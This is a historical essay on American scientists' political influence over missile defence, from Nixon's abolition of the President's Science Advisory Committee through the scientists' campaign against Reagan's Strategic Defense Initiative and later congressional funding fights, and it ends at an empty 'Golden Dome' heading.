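There is much more direct evidence that public dissent angered Nixon. He revoked Long's appointment over the ABM. Stever calls the challenges to Safeguard and the SST an immediate reason for the abolition, and Primack and von Hippel thought frustration with advisers like Garwin was at least partly responsible. Still, Garwin's term ended in 1972, so Nixon did not have to abolish the committee to get rid of him. Stever also considers it "simplistic" to explain the decision by the ABM alone.

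The Vietnam War made relations worse, and Hammond lost a job because of it. In 1981 the American Physical Society surveyed nuclear physicists, who agreed almost unanimously that their profession's prestige had suffered greatly during the war. But PSAC was not a centre of antiwar protest. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another of Primack and von Hippel's chapters, criticises prominent science advisers for confining their doubts about the war to a secret 1966 report that opposed bombing North Vietnam only on the grounds that it was ineffective. The war therefore explains Nixon's hostility to academic scientists in general better than it explains why he closed this committee.

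PSAC had also been losing influence for years. Under Eisenhower, it and the science adviser were almost the only source of advice on national security within the White House. Stever dates the change to Kennedy's presidency, when McGeorge Bundy greatly enlarged the staff of the National Security Council. The science advisers meanwhile took on the environment, food and energy, where they could offer fewer clear answers. Johnson's White House began to lose confidence in them as the Vietnam War continued.

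Under Nixon the committee mattered even less. John Baldeschwieler, a member and deputy director of the science office, recalled that the White House sent recommendations back for reworking if they left out the option the president wanted. When Nixon abolished the committee, Wiesner said Nixon was only recognising how things had stood throughout his administration. Nixon's plan also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, so the cuts were not limited to scientists.

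This decline also helps to explain the dissent, because advisers have little reason to appeal to Congress when the president listens to them. In a conversation that The Harvard Crimson published in 1972, Kistiakowsky recalled that PSAC had fought similar battles with the military in its early years, but entirely in secret. Wiesner said that after the estrangement from Johnson "it became necessary to take the battle elsewhere".

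The most likely explanation is that scientists went public because Johnson had stopped listening, that this angered Nixon, and that by 1973 he got so little from the committee that he lost almost nothing by abolishing it. Memories of 1964 may have added to his dislike, but the explanation does not depend on them.

### Should Garwin have resigned?

James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, believed that members of PSAC were there to serve the president and should resign if they could not support his policies. He wrote that he respected Garwin's conclusions but "still cannot defend this act". Killian had himself testified against Safeguard, so he objected only to scientists criticising a president in public while they were advising him.

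The older advisers had taken this rule very seriously. Kistiakowsky had vague qualms about testifying for the test ban treaty in 1963, even though he had left full-time government work and the administration had asked him to appear.

Primack and von Hippel thought an adviser's first loyalty was to the public. Defenders of confidentiality compared advisers to lawyers, but a lawyer represents one side of a dispute, and here the government had most of the experts. Primack and von Hippel conceded that an adviser who spoke out might lose his access and that a "yes man" might replace him. But they suspected that advisers who kept quiet to preserve their influence usually overestimated what they would later achieve with it.

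The debate over the supersonic transport (SST) supports them on one point. The official in charge of the SST project told the Senate that the aircraft would do no significant environmental harm and that the government's scientific advisers agreed. Those claims were hard to reconcile with the advice Nixon had received. If every adviser had behaved like DuBridge, Congress would have had less reason to doubt them.

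Garwin could have resigned before testifying. Congress would have heard the same testimony, and Nixon would have had less reason to distrust the remaining members. But this probably would not have saved the committee, since Nixon punished Long for his views on the ABM years after Long had left PSAC.

Primack and von Hippel concluded that the White House had apparently abolished PSAC "precisely because it was not exploitable enough". They meant that officials wanted scientists to lend authority to decisions already made, which fits Baldeschwieler's account well. But Nixon could have kept appointing new members until the committee was compliant, instead of abolishing it. He may have decided that he did not need even a compliant committee.

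### The 1972 treaty

In May 1972, a few months before PSAC's last meeting, Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union, which limited each country to two small defensive sites. The scientists lost their access to the White House just after winning most of what they wanted on missile defence. Wiesner had estimated that the fight over the ABM limited the waste to a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion.

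Bridger credits the scientists' unity and technical arguments with turning Congress against the system and preparing the way for the treaty. This gives them a little too much credit, because the United States did build a Safeguard site and ran it until February 1976. Nixon also had his own reasons to sign. He badly wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, and when he announced Safeguard he had already rejected defending the whole population against Soviet attack, because he thought it would start an arms race the United States could not win. The scientists probably did more to make a large system politically difficult than to change Nixon's mind.

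Primack and von Hippel found that scientists' public activities affected the outcome of every controversy they studied much more than confidential advice did. But they chose issues that had become national debates, and successful confidential advice seldom leads to one. Kistiakowsky helped stop an earlier SST project in about 1960, under Eisenhower, without a public debate. When Nixon abolished PSAC, scientists lost the chance to stop projects before a national debate began.

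### What replaced PSAC

PSAC had eighteen members who met for two days every month, and several hundred more scientists sat on its panels. The science adviser also had about a dozen scientists on his full-time staff, according to Primack and von Hippel. In July 1973 the administration gave the adviser's job to Stever, who had to do it while running the NSF. In an August 1974 letter to Gerald Ford's counsel, held by the Ford Library, the National Academy of Sciences wrote that most people who had studied the problem considered these arrangements insufficient.

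Ford, a Republican, set up temporary advisory panels in 1975, partly to repair relations with scientists. The following year Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which again gave the White House a science office and included a presidential advisory committee. The office survived, but Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, dismantled the new committee after he became president. *Living in the shadow of Sputnik* (2007), by the historian Zuoyue Wang, still described presidential science advice as much reduced from the days of PSAC.

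## How did scientists' opposition to Star Wars become a party matter?

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Physicists who doubted this was possible no longer had a committee with the standing of the President's Science Advisory Committee to take their objections to the president, and many argued in public. By 1987 the Senate was voting on Reagan's program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, largely along party lines. But voters and members of the House had already divided by party in the first half of 1985, before most of the scientists' protest began, so the scientists probably added to a division that had other causes.

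### What Reagan proposed

The administration expected SDI research to cost $26 billion over five years. A later president would decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything. Officials described a layered defence in a pamphlet held in the same White House file as the Strategic Defense Initiative Coalition's *A Proposal to Promote the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). The first layer would destroy missiles while their engines were still burning, when a single hit would eliminate every warhead on board. The next would attack the device that releases the warheads. Any warheads that got past it would spend tens of minutes in space, where the defenders would have to find and hit them one by one. A last layer would attack the remaining warheads near the end of their flight. Researchers were studying lasers, particle beams and fast projectiles for these jobs.

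Physicists mainly doubted that such weapons could stop nearly every warhead. Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, points out that the defence would probably have had to intercept thousands of warheads without a miss, because even one getting through would be devastating. If the Soviets launched 5,000 warheads and the defence stopped 99%, 50 would still land. The Soviets could also respond to a partial defence by building more missiles, so many physicists thought SDI might make war more likely even if it partly worked. Tests in space would also break the treaty Nixon had signed in 1972.

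SDI officials complained that physicists misunderstood the programme's goal. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, told Physics Today that they wrongly believed it was a "perfect defense". He had a point about the research, but Reagan had encouraged the belief. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator who supported SDI, said that very few informed people in either party defined it in anything like the way the president did. Scientists who judged SDI by its declared goal were therefore disputing what the president had said, even when they agreed with the officials who ran the programme.

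### The Union of Concerned Scientists' campaign

The Union of Concerned Scientists launched its campaign on 30 May 1985 with support from about 1,000 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates. The small campaign cost $90,000, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. The group ran a television commercial in the Washington area in which a boy with a teddy bear sings "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" until an explosion fills the screen with light. It also bought a full page in The New York Times.

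The Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* reported that the scientists urged both the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate a total ban on testing and deploying weapons in space. Richard Garwin, who had fought Nixon over the supersonic transport, presented the appeal with Henry Kendall, the MIT physicist who led the group.

The newspaper advertisement was much more combative. The group recalled that some scientists had at first seen SDI as "just another political gimmick", or as the romantic vision of advisers who knew nothing of scientific or military reality, and called the programme technologically naive, militarily foolhardy, economically ruinous and morally repugnant. Physicists could speak with authority about the technology, and a few, like Garwin, knew a great deal about military strategy, but they had no special authority on the economics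 or the morals.

Arno Penzias of Bell Labs refused to sign, although Robert Wilson, who had shared a Nobel Prize with him, did. Penzias called the group's statement "more polemic than science" and said scientists should wait for the data. This was sensible advice about whether a particular laser would work, but less useful for predicting whether the Soviets would respond to a defence by building more missiles, since experiments couldn't settle that.

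### The pledge to refuse SDI money

Faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois went further and organised a boycott. They wrote a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and circulated it nationally among scientists and engineers. By May 1986 it had about 6,500 signatures and, by the organisers' count, majorities in 59 physics departments had signed. Signing meant giving up a growing source of money, except for those who would never have applied for it.

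The signers began with the technical claim that no defence could be reliable enough to protect the American population. They argued that a lesser system would speed up the arms race and endanger arms control. They also feared for academic freedom, because officials conceded that they might classify any unclassified project that succeeded. Their last argument was openly political. They wrote that a researcher who took SDI money would lend a university's name to the program just when its managers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress.

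The boycotters had good grounds for treating an SDI research grant as a political statement, since the programme's managers seem to have done so first. James Ionson, who directed SDI's science programme, told university researchers in March 1985 that academic participation would "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program". MIT's president, Paul Gray, protested that the programme was trying to use universities as "political instruments". Nunn complained that the administration was handing out research projects to "buy intellectual support".

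In *Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton describes how the boycotting scientists moved between scientific and political language while building a social movement. She argues that the language they chose helped them challenge military research at universities but also kept their new identities in line with existing institutions. In the pledge, for example, signers refused the money "as working scientists and engineers", and their profession gave the refusal weight. But because they had spoken as scientists, they could be accused of passing off politics as science whenever they turned to treaties or Congress. The accusation was a little unfair, since they had stated their political purpose in the pledge.

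Jack Ruina made a different objection in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. He was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but he urged extreme caution in pressing colleagues over what research to do "as a way of conveying political messages". Academics constantly judge one another's work on its merits, and he thought it would damage universities if they also began to judge "what cause is just". Signing the pledge was voluntary, but its organisers publicised the number of departments where most people had signed, and a young physicist in one of them would have known what many of his seniors thought. Ruina considered such pressure harmful even when it was informal.

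### The letter from the laboratories

Scientists in industrial and government laboratories could not easily join the boycott. They had little control over where their money came from, and for some, promising to refuse SDI funds would have meant promising to resign. *Open Letter to Congress* (Anderson, Backus and colleagues, 1986) instead asked Congress to limit SDI to the scale of exploratory research while it studied the costs, risks and alternatives. Pierre Hohenberg, one of the sponsors, said they wanted to hold SDI to being the research programme the administration claimed it was.

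The letter's fourteen sponsors included five Nobel laureates and Jack Kerrebrock, who had been a senior NASA official under Reagan. They wrote that the administration had given the "erroneous impression" of almost unanimous support for Star Wars among scientists. They also promised to try to stop anyone from attributing views to the signers that were not in the letter. Theirs was the most cautious of the scientists' campaigns and the closest to what most physicists wanted.

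### Two polls of scientists

The Union of Concerned Scientists commissioned its random survey of physicists because petitions do not show how many people disagree with them. Peter D. Hart Research Associates interviewed the physicists by telephone for about 25 minutes each. They judged SDI a step in the wrong direction by nearly two to one. They opposed deploying it by 62% to 23% and testing it by 49% to 43%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. They also thought, by 83% to 11%, that the Soviets could find ways around a system that worked against current Soviet weapons.

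The group that paid for the survey had a stake in the result. But with a random sample of 549, chance would normally shift a figure by only about four percentage points, far less than the gap on the main question. Some answers were also awkward for SDI's opponents, since most physicists supported research that the boycotters had pledged not to do.

More of the physicists approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber, so general hostility to weapons explains their opposition to Star Wars no better than hostility to Reagan does.

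William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, ran a very different poll in the spring of 1986. He had used a similar survey when he helped lead the campaign against the supersonic transport. This time he wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States. In the first sentence of his letter he called SDI "doomed to failure", and he made clear that he would use the answers to persuade Congress to curtail it. Of the 530 who replied, 461 were against SDI and 20 were for it.

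An editor at the magazine Public Opinion said she would never publish such a poll. Shurcliff had announced his own view, so members who supported SDI had little reason to reply. His respondents opposed it by 23 to 1, while Hart's physicists opposed it by less than 2 to 1. Academy members may have been more opposed than other physicists, but Shurcliff's poll cannot show by how much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' list is better evidence, because 700 Academy members had signed it, equal to nearly half the number Shurcliff wrote to, and counting signatures required no guess about people who had not replied.

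In a January 1985 CBS News/New York Times survey, 62% of Americans thought a Star Wars system could work and 23% thought it could not. A scientist who spoke for most physicists on this question was therefore contradicting most voters as well as the president.

### How SDI's supporters responded

At the press conference that opened the Union of Concerned Scientists' campaign, three people who later admitted they were not reporters harangued the speakers. One asked Garwin whether he had ever served in the military. Garwin said he had not, but that he had contributed to the hydrogen bomb and sat on a Pentagon advisory board. The questioner sneered that Garwin still considered himself a defence expert. Another wrongly accused him of saying that the United States should sit idly by while the Soviets built a defence. Physics Today called these outbursts "partisan polemics", but did not report who,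 if anyone, had sent the three. Hecklers had also troubled SDI's chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, who said the debate was "turning nasty and divisive".

Senior officials joined in. Secretary of State George Shultz, who as Nixon's treasury secretary had helped close the White House science office, rebuked brilliant scientists for promoting political ideas that were neither responsible "nor particularly brilliant".

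Phyllis Schlafly gave two reasons for her charge that the critics were offering political opinions. She wrote that a chart on a Pentagon wall, which SDI supporters called "the Garwin curve", showed how Garwin and his colleagues had cut their estimate of the satellites a defence would need from 2,400 to fewer than 100. She also claimed that Hans Bethe had conceded most of the scientific arguments but still opposed SDI, so his remaining reasons had to be political. The shrinking estimate is a fair reason to distrust the first figure, but it does not show that politics produced it. A defence with fewer satellites would still have faced the problem of Soviet countermeasures, and Bethe could have conceded several technical points and still thought that problem decisive.

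Gregory Fossedal made a more careful criticism in The Wall Street Journal. He wanted physicists to take part in the debate, but thought they had wasted their efforts on treaties and Soviet foreign policy while leaving specific technical questions unanswered. The American Physical Society was already studying some of those questions and published its report in 1987.

Supporters of SDI also organised. The Strategic Defense Initiative Coalition proposed a "broad-based, non-partisan" campaign to promote the programme, monitor the press and counter its opponents. Its proposal warned of Soviet propaganda and, a few paragraphs later, listed the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Federation of American Scientists and the Council for a Livable World among the "major anti-defense organizations". Although it did not call them Democrats, Reagan's party was campaigning on military strength, so readers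 could easily infer that "anti-defense" scientists sided with the Democrats.

The physicist Frederick Seitz, who had also helped to found the George C. Marshall Institute, was acting chairman of the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, a group of experts who defended SDI. Its signatories included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. In May 1986 its spokesman, Martin Hoffert, told a Senate subcommittee that it was "unscientific and unwise" to oppose SDI hastily at such an early stage, and that a defence made good moral sense. The committee was tiny compared with the boycott, but it gave senators eminent names to cite if they wanted to say that scientists disagreed.

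One Pentagon official, Donald Hicks, wanted to withhold research money from the critics. He told senators at his confirmation hearing in July 1985 that he did not much want to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". He was demanding loyalty to the department and said nothing about party, but physicists who depended on Pentagon grants might still have worried.

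By the spring of 1986 the two sides were hardly talking. SDI officials failed to appear at an evening session of the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington. Worden said the session had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI", and one speech partly supported his complaint. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist, compared physicists who supported SDI to Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who imposed false biology with Stalin's backing. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* reports that he called them "political ideologues and hucksters in science". Schlafly had made a similar charge against SDI's critics, and both accusations encouraged onlookers to attribute physicists' technical judgments to their politics.

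### How Congress divided

Some Republicans also had doubts about SDI at first. In June 1984 Charles Percy, one of the Republicans who had opposed the supersonic transport, proposed an amendment to limit SDI's funding. The Senate killed it 47 to 45, according to the congressional database Voteview.

On 4 June 1985 the Republican-controlled Senate rejected several cuts to SDI's proposed $2.9 billion budget. William Proxmire, a Democrat, offered an amendment to spend $1.89 billion, co-sponsored by John Chafee, a Republican, which lost by 57 to 38. Chafee argued that a defence would only drive the Soviets to improve their offence. John Kerry's proposal to hold spending at the current $1.4 billion lost by 78 to 21. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rejects ‘Star Wars’ Cuts* doesn't give the votes by party, but even if all 21 were Democrats, fewer than half of the Senate's 47 Democrats voted for the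 freeze. Barry Goldwater, the scientists' opponent in 1964 and now chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said it was increasingly obvious that senators did not trust the programme.

The House divided much more sharply on 20 June. The coalition included the votes by party with its proposal.

| Proposed SDI budget for 1986 | Sponsor | Republicans, for–against | Democrats, for–against | Result |
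|---|---|---|---|---|
| $954 million | Dellums (Democrat) | 3–176 | 99–144 | Rejected |
| $1.4 billion | Mavroules (Democrat) | 4–176 | 151–92 | Rejected |
| $2.1 billion | Dicks (Democrat) | 12–167 | 183–54 | Rejected |
| $2.5 billion | Price (Democrat) | 165–11 | 91–139 | Adopted |
| $2.9 billion | Holt (Republican) | 145–33 | 24–209 | Rejected |
| $3.7 billion | Courter (Republican) | 97–83 | 7–232 | Rejected |

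No budget won a majority of both parties. Most Democrats voted to freeze spending, and nearly all Republicans voted against the freeze. But 83 Republicans also voted against the full $3.7 billion Reagan wanted. Southern Democrats supported the final figure by 62 to 13, while northern Democrats opposed it by 126 to 29. Even the deepest cut proposed would have left almost $1 billion for research. The parties were arguing over how fast the programme should grow, so they were closer to each other than Reagan was to the boycotting scientists.

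The Senate became more evenly divided on Star Wars over the next year. In August 1986 it blocked a cut to its funding by 50 votes to 49 (Voteview, *Key Vote 99th Congress > Senate > Vote 557*). Democrats won control of the Senate that November. The main dispute in 1987 was legal, because the administration had announced a new reading of the 1972 treaty that would allow more testing in space. Nunn and fellow Democrat Carl Levin wanted to forbid such tests unless Congress approved them.

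Republicans filibustered the restriction on Star Wars testing for four months. An early vote to end the filibuster failed despite a 52 to 36 majority, in which three Republicans joined every Democrat present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vote Fails to End Filibuster on 'Star Wars'*. In September the Senate approved the restriction by 58 to 38. At least four Republicans must have voted for it, because Democrats held only 54 seats, although the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of 'Star Wars' System* described the vote as "along party lines".

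These votes are poor evidence that senators had divided over the physicists' main argument. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes 58-38 to Limit ‘Star Wars’ Tests* (1987), Nunn was among the Senate's strongest supporters of SDI spending, and he called the issue "a power-of-the-purse question". A senator could think SDI would work and still insist that a president may not reinterpret a treaty alone.

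Five days later the Senate split 50–50 over an $800 million funding cut, so at least four Democrats must have opposed it. Vice President George Bush broke the tie to save the funds.

### Did the scientists cause the division?

Voters had begun to divide over SDI before the Union of Concerned Scientists launched its campaign. In February 1985 the pollster Arthur Finkelstein asked 1,005 Americans whether they favoured "Star Wars". Republicans favoured it by 48% to 26%, while Democrats opposed it by 47% to 29%. When he asked whether the government should defend Americans against Soviet missiles, 94% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats said yes. Almost anyone would say yes to the second question, because it mentioned no cost, weapon or treaty. Still, the answers suggest that Democrats objected to SDI more than to the idea of a defence.

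Some physicists had criticised SDI since 1983 and may have influenced those early opinions, but Democratic politicians had criticised it too. The coalition blamed Senator Edward Kennedy for the name "Star Wars". A voter could therefore take a cue from Reagan or Kennedy without having heard of any physicist. Not everyone had picked up such a cue, since only 15% of Finkelstein's respondents said that "Star Wars" brought the president's programme to mind, while 28% thought of the film.

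The timing of the House votes also counts against blaming the scientists for the party split. Republicans rejected a modest cut to Star Wars funding by 167 to 12 only three weeks after the Union of Concerned Scientists began its $90,000 advertising campaign, which can hardly have produced that margin. Most of the Republicans were supporting a popular president of their own party on a programme he had announced himself.

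The scientists' opposition made the Democrats' case more persuasive, and Democrats used it against Reagan personally. During the debate on the $800 million cut, Senator Dale Bumpers cited 36 members of the National Academy who opposed one of SDI's proposed weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush's Vote Averts Senate Cut in 'Star Wars' Funding* quotes him contrasting "a President, who is a former actor" with the country's leading scientists. At the 1986 physics meeting, physicists in turn repeatedly cited a report by aides to three Democratic senators. The aides had interviewed more than 75 people working on SDI and found no evidence for the breakthroughs its managers claimed. The report may well have been right, but Republicans had reason to see the scientists and the Democrats as allies.

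The Union of Concerned Scientists could have made itself harder to attack by not ridiculing the president's advisers and by leaving out the moral and economic claims that Schlafly easily criticized. But more restraint would probably have changed few Republican votes. The laboratory scientists wrote politely and included a former Reagan official, yet agreeing with them still meant telling the president that his goal was out of reach.

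In the 1960s, scientists opposed much the same missile defence system under Johnson and then under Nixon, which was good evidence that they objected to the system and not to the president's party. SDI's critics could not offer that evidence while Reagan was in office, because no Democratic president had proposed SDI.

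## What did the campaign against Star Wars achieve, and what lasted?

Congress never gave Reagan all the money he wanted for SDI, and no president has yet deployed the space weapons he hoped for. The scientists' campaign contributed to both results, along with budget deficits and the end of the Cold War. But the treaty the scientists were defending lasted only until 2002, when a Republican president withdrew from it. Later Democratic presidents kept the nationwide missile defence it had forbidden.

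### Congress and the SDI budget

Congress cut the Pentagon's request for SDI every year from 1985 to 1990, yet the programme's budget grew every year. The figures in the table, in billions of dollars, come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-08* and leave out a few hundred million dollars a year that went through the Energy Department.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Approved | Cut |
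|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% |

The administration asked for so much that Congress could refuse a large part of it and still increase spending. For 1986, the administration requested more than two and a half times what it had received for 1985. Congress cut the request by about a quarter, and the budget doubled anyway. Congress's cuts look smaller in 1989 and 1990 partly because the requests had stopped growing. George Bush himself cut $1 billion from the $5.6 billion that Reagan had planned for 1990, as Fisher noted in *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto* (1989).

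Congress's restraint is better judged against what the Pentagon had planned to spend on missile defence before Reagan's speech. Physics Today's *SDI* (1987) put that at $11.2 billion for 1985 to 1989. The administration later wanted $26 billion for SDI's first five years, and Congress approved $14.7 billion, only about $3.5 billion more than the Pentagon's earlier plan.

Scientists can claim part of the credit for the budget cuts. Congress had already cut the 1985 request before the Union of Concerned Scientists launched its campaign, but it made its deepest cuts, for 1987 and 1988, after scientists had organised. In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, wrote that "budget growth in SDI has outpaced the progress in technology". The scientists from industrial and government laboratories made much the same complaint that year.

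Legislators also had reasons to oppose SDI that were unrelated to physics. In 1985 opponents seized on a finding that SDI had spent only 2.5% of its money five months into the fiscal year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*, they planned to argue that a government with a huge deficit should start by cutting SDI. In 1987 the administration's new interpretation of the 1972 treaty angered other legislators.

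Bush's tie-breaking vote that September made little difference. It defeated an amendment that would have left SDI with $3.7 billion for 1988. The House had voted for $3.1 billion, and the two chambers settled on $3.6 billion, slightly less than the amendment would have provided.

Two years later the Senate voted 66 to 34 to freeze SDI's budget, the first time it had refused the program an increase. The Senate added $600 million two days later, but only because Sam Nunn wanted room to bargain with the House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Uses Ploy to Boost Funding for 'Star Wars'; Defense Bill Voted*. Congress finally cut SDI's budget in 1991, to $2.9 billion, after communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe.

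### Ashton Carter's paper for Congress

Congress had an independent technical assessment of SDI by April 1984, more than a year before the Union of Concerned Scientists' campaign. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small agency that advised Congress on science, commissioned the assessment from Ashton Carter, a physicist at MIT who later became Barack Obama's defence secretary. Carter had full access to classified studies.

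*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984) judged a perfect or near-perfect defence so unlikely that neither the public nor the government should plan on having one. One reason was that the Soviets could shorten the time a defence had to act. Lasers or other weapons in space would have to hit the largest Soviet missiles while their engines burned, which took about five minutes. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile could burn out in less than a minute if it carried a quarter less payload. It would then finish burning inside the atmosphere, where some of the proposed beams could not reach it.

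Carter was much less definite about partial defences. He called their wisdom controversial and thought that older kinds of interceptor, which attack warheads later in flight, might be good enough for modest goals. He also complained that SDI's goal was unclear, so there was no standard for judging its progress.

Republicans disagreed about the paper. Larry Pressler, a Republican senator who had requested it with the Democrat Paul Tsongas, released it himself and cited it as proof that there was "little or no hope" of beam weapons ending the nuclear threat. Two other Republicans wanted an investigation into whether OTA had revealed secrets. Orrin Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee for one, and James McClure asked the FBI, which did not investigate. These details come from Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), a hostile account that the Heritage Foundation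 published that November.

The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent it to three outside reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, a retired Air Force general and William Perry, a former Pentagon official. All three told him to stand by it. Warner dismisses them as unsympathetic to missile defence, but offers evidence of this only for Townes. His criticism of Carter is stronger, because Carter had co-chaired a forum on space defence for the Union of Concerned Scientists that same April.

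The way OTA published the paper also made it easier to attack. A formal OTA report needed the approval of a board of twelve legislators, six from each party. Background papers like Carter's did not, and his cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that Gibbons could spend without asking the board. Commentators nevertheless quoted it as OTA's official verdict, and SDI's supporters could correctly reply that the board had not approved it.

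The Office of Technology Assessment followed it with a full assessment in 1985. Guyford Stever, Nixon's last science adviser, chaired the advisory panel. Warner counted about four opponents of SDI on the panel for every supporter. Some imbalance was to be expected, since most physicists had doubts about SDI, but the panel was much more lopsided than the profession.

### The American Physical Society's study

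The American Physical Society took longer over its own study and chose people whom the Pentagon could not easily call campaigners. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs led a group that included scientists from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the US Military Academy and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. They studied lasers and particle beams and left out costs, arms control and politics.

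The group published its findings in 1987 in a report to the society, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis). It found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Chemical lasers were the closest, about a hundredfold short. Excimer lasers, which many people thought more promising, needed about ten thousand times more energy in each pulse. The group also warned that attacking the weapons' platforms might be easier and cheaper for the Soviets than building them would be for the United States.

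Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that even in the best circumstances, an informed decision about such weapons would require a decade or more of intensive research. They did not say the weapons were impossible, but their estimate made the administration's plan to decide in the early 1990s look unrealistic.

SDI's supporters questioned whether the panel should have interpreted its subject so broadly, as Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*. Even if they were right, the lasers were a hundred times too weak. But many supporters had already stopped relying on lasers. In late 1986 a group of conservatives in Congress, including the Republicans Dan Quayle and Jack Kemp, told Reagan that ten more years of feasibility studies was "not politically sustainable". They wanted simpler, mostly ground-based weapons by the end of the decade. Gregory Fossedal proposed a similar plan in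 The New Republic and called it "SDI for Democrats". The scientists' criticism of exotic weapons probably encouraged supporters to change the programme as well as helping Congress to cut it.

Scientific opinion did reach the Senate floor. In 1987, Scribner wrote in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* that many members of Congress knew SDI was losing technical credibility, and he listed the physicists' study among its setbacks. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the debate over the $800 million cut, the Democrat Bennett Johnston argued that most reputable scientists had discredited space-based rockets. He could not have taken that claim from the physicists' report, which considered such rockets only as support for beam weapons. He even wanted the administration to concentrate on lasers instead. Pete Wilson, a Republican, said this meant "to drop the ham to pick up the weenie". Johnston's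 preference made sense if the aim was to keep SDI in the laboratory, because lasers were far from ready.

### Why did Congress close the Office of Technology Assessment?

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, and OTA closed the following September after Congress stopped funding it. Some of SDI's defenders had resented the agency. Ted Stevens, the senior Republican on OTA's board, said in March 1984 that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the agency by taking up such partisan issues.

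But OTA survived for eleven years after that warning and went on criticising SDI. Another long OTA study, *SDI* (1988), examined whether the system could survive an attack and whether its software would work. The delay is not conclusive, because Republicans did not control both chambers until 1995 and could not have closed OTA on their own before then.

The new majority's other cuts are better evidence. It had promised to shrink Congress, and it also removed about a third of committee staff and reduced the budget of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors. OTA was small and had few defenders outside Washington. Its critics said that it was slow, since a full report took one to two years, and that other agencies could do its work. These complaints were older than SDI. In the 1970s, legislators had accused OTA first of producing too many short analyses and then of neglecting committees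 in favor of long-range studies.

Even at the height of the quarrel, Warner wrote that OTA performed an important function, and he recommended closer supervision rather than abolition. Some Republicans, including Amo Houghton of New York, tried to save it in 1995. Budget cutting and doubts about OTA's usefulness therefore explain the closure better than revenge for the SDI reports, though those reports may have lost OTA Republican supporters it later needed.

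### Missile defence after the Cold War

Democrats and Republicans briefly agreed on missile defence in 1991. The Missile Defense Act, which Bush signed that December, called for a single site with 100 ground-based interceptors, which the 1972 treaty allowed, by 1996. In July 1992 the Democratic-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee cut $1.1 billion from the budget request and delayed the site until 2002. Spring (1992), in *The Senate Armed Services Committee's About Face on the Missile Defense Act*, accused the committee of breaking its promise. His complaint about the timetable was fair, but the Soviet Union had dissolved three weeks after Bush signed the act, so senators had good reason to reconsider.

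Congressional Democrats also cut funding requests from Bill Clinton, a president of their own party. They took about a quarter off his request for fiscal 1994, roughly the same share as they had taken off Reagan's for 1986. This is good evidence that they objected to the programme and not just to Republican presidents.

The pattern reversed as soon as Republicans won the majority in 1994. House Republicans had promised to renew the commitment to national missile defence in their election platform, the Contract with America. Over the next three fiscal years Clinton asked for $8.3 billion and Congress approved $10.9 billion. In December 1995 he vetoed a defence bill partly because it required a national system by 2003.

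Events abroad then helped the Republicans. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could build a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to. North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan the next month. In 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for the National Missile Defense Act, which made it national policy to deploy a defence against a limited attack as soon as technology allowed. Clinton signed it, but in September 2000 he left the deployment decision to his successor, after interceptors missed their targets in two of three tests.

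George W. Bush, who had fewer doubts, announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Spending on missile defence rose from $4.8 billion in fiscal 2001 to $7.8 billion in 2002. The Pentagon replaced SDI's successor with the Missile Defense Agency. CSIS's *MDA and the Color of Money* explains that the new agency's job was to field weapons, whereas SDI had begun as a research programme. The agency put the first interceptors in Alaska in 2004.

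Democrats did not undo this. When they controlled both chambers of Congress, they approved $8.7 billion of the $8.9 billion that Bush requested for 2008. Under Obama, the budget stayed between about $7.6 billion and $8.5 billion from 2010 to 2016, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. That is about twice the 1990 figure, though much of the difference is inflation.

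### Golden Dome

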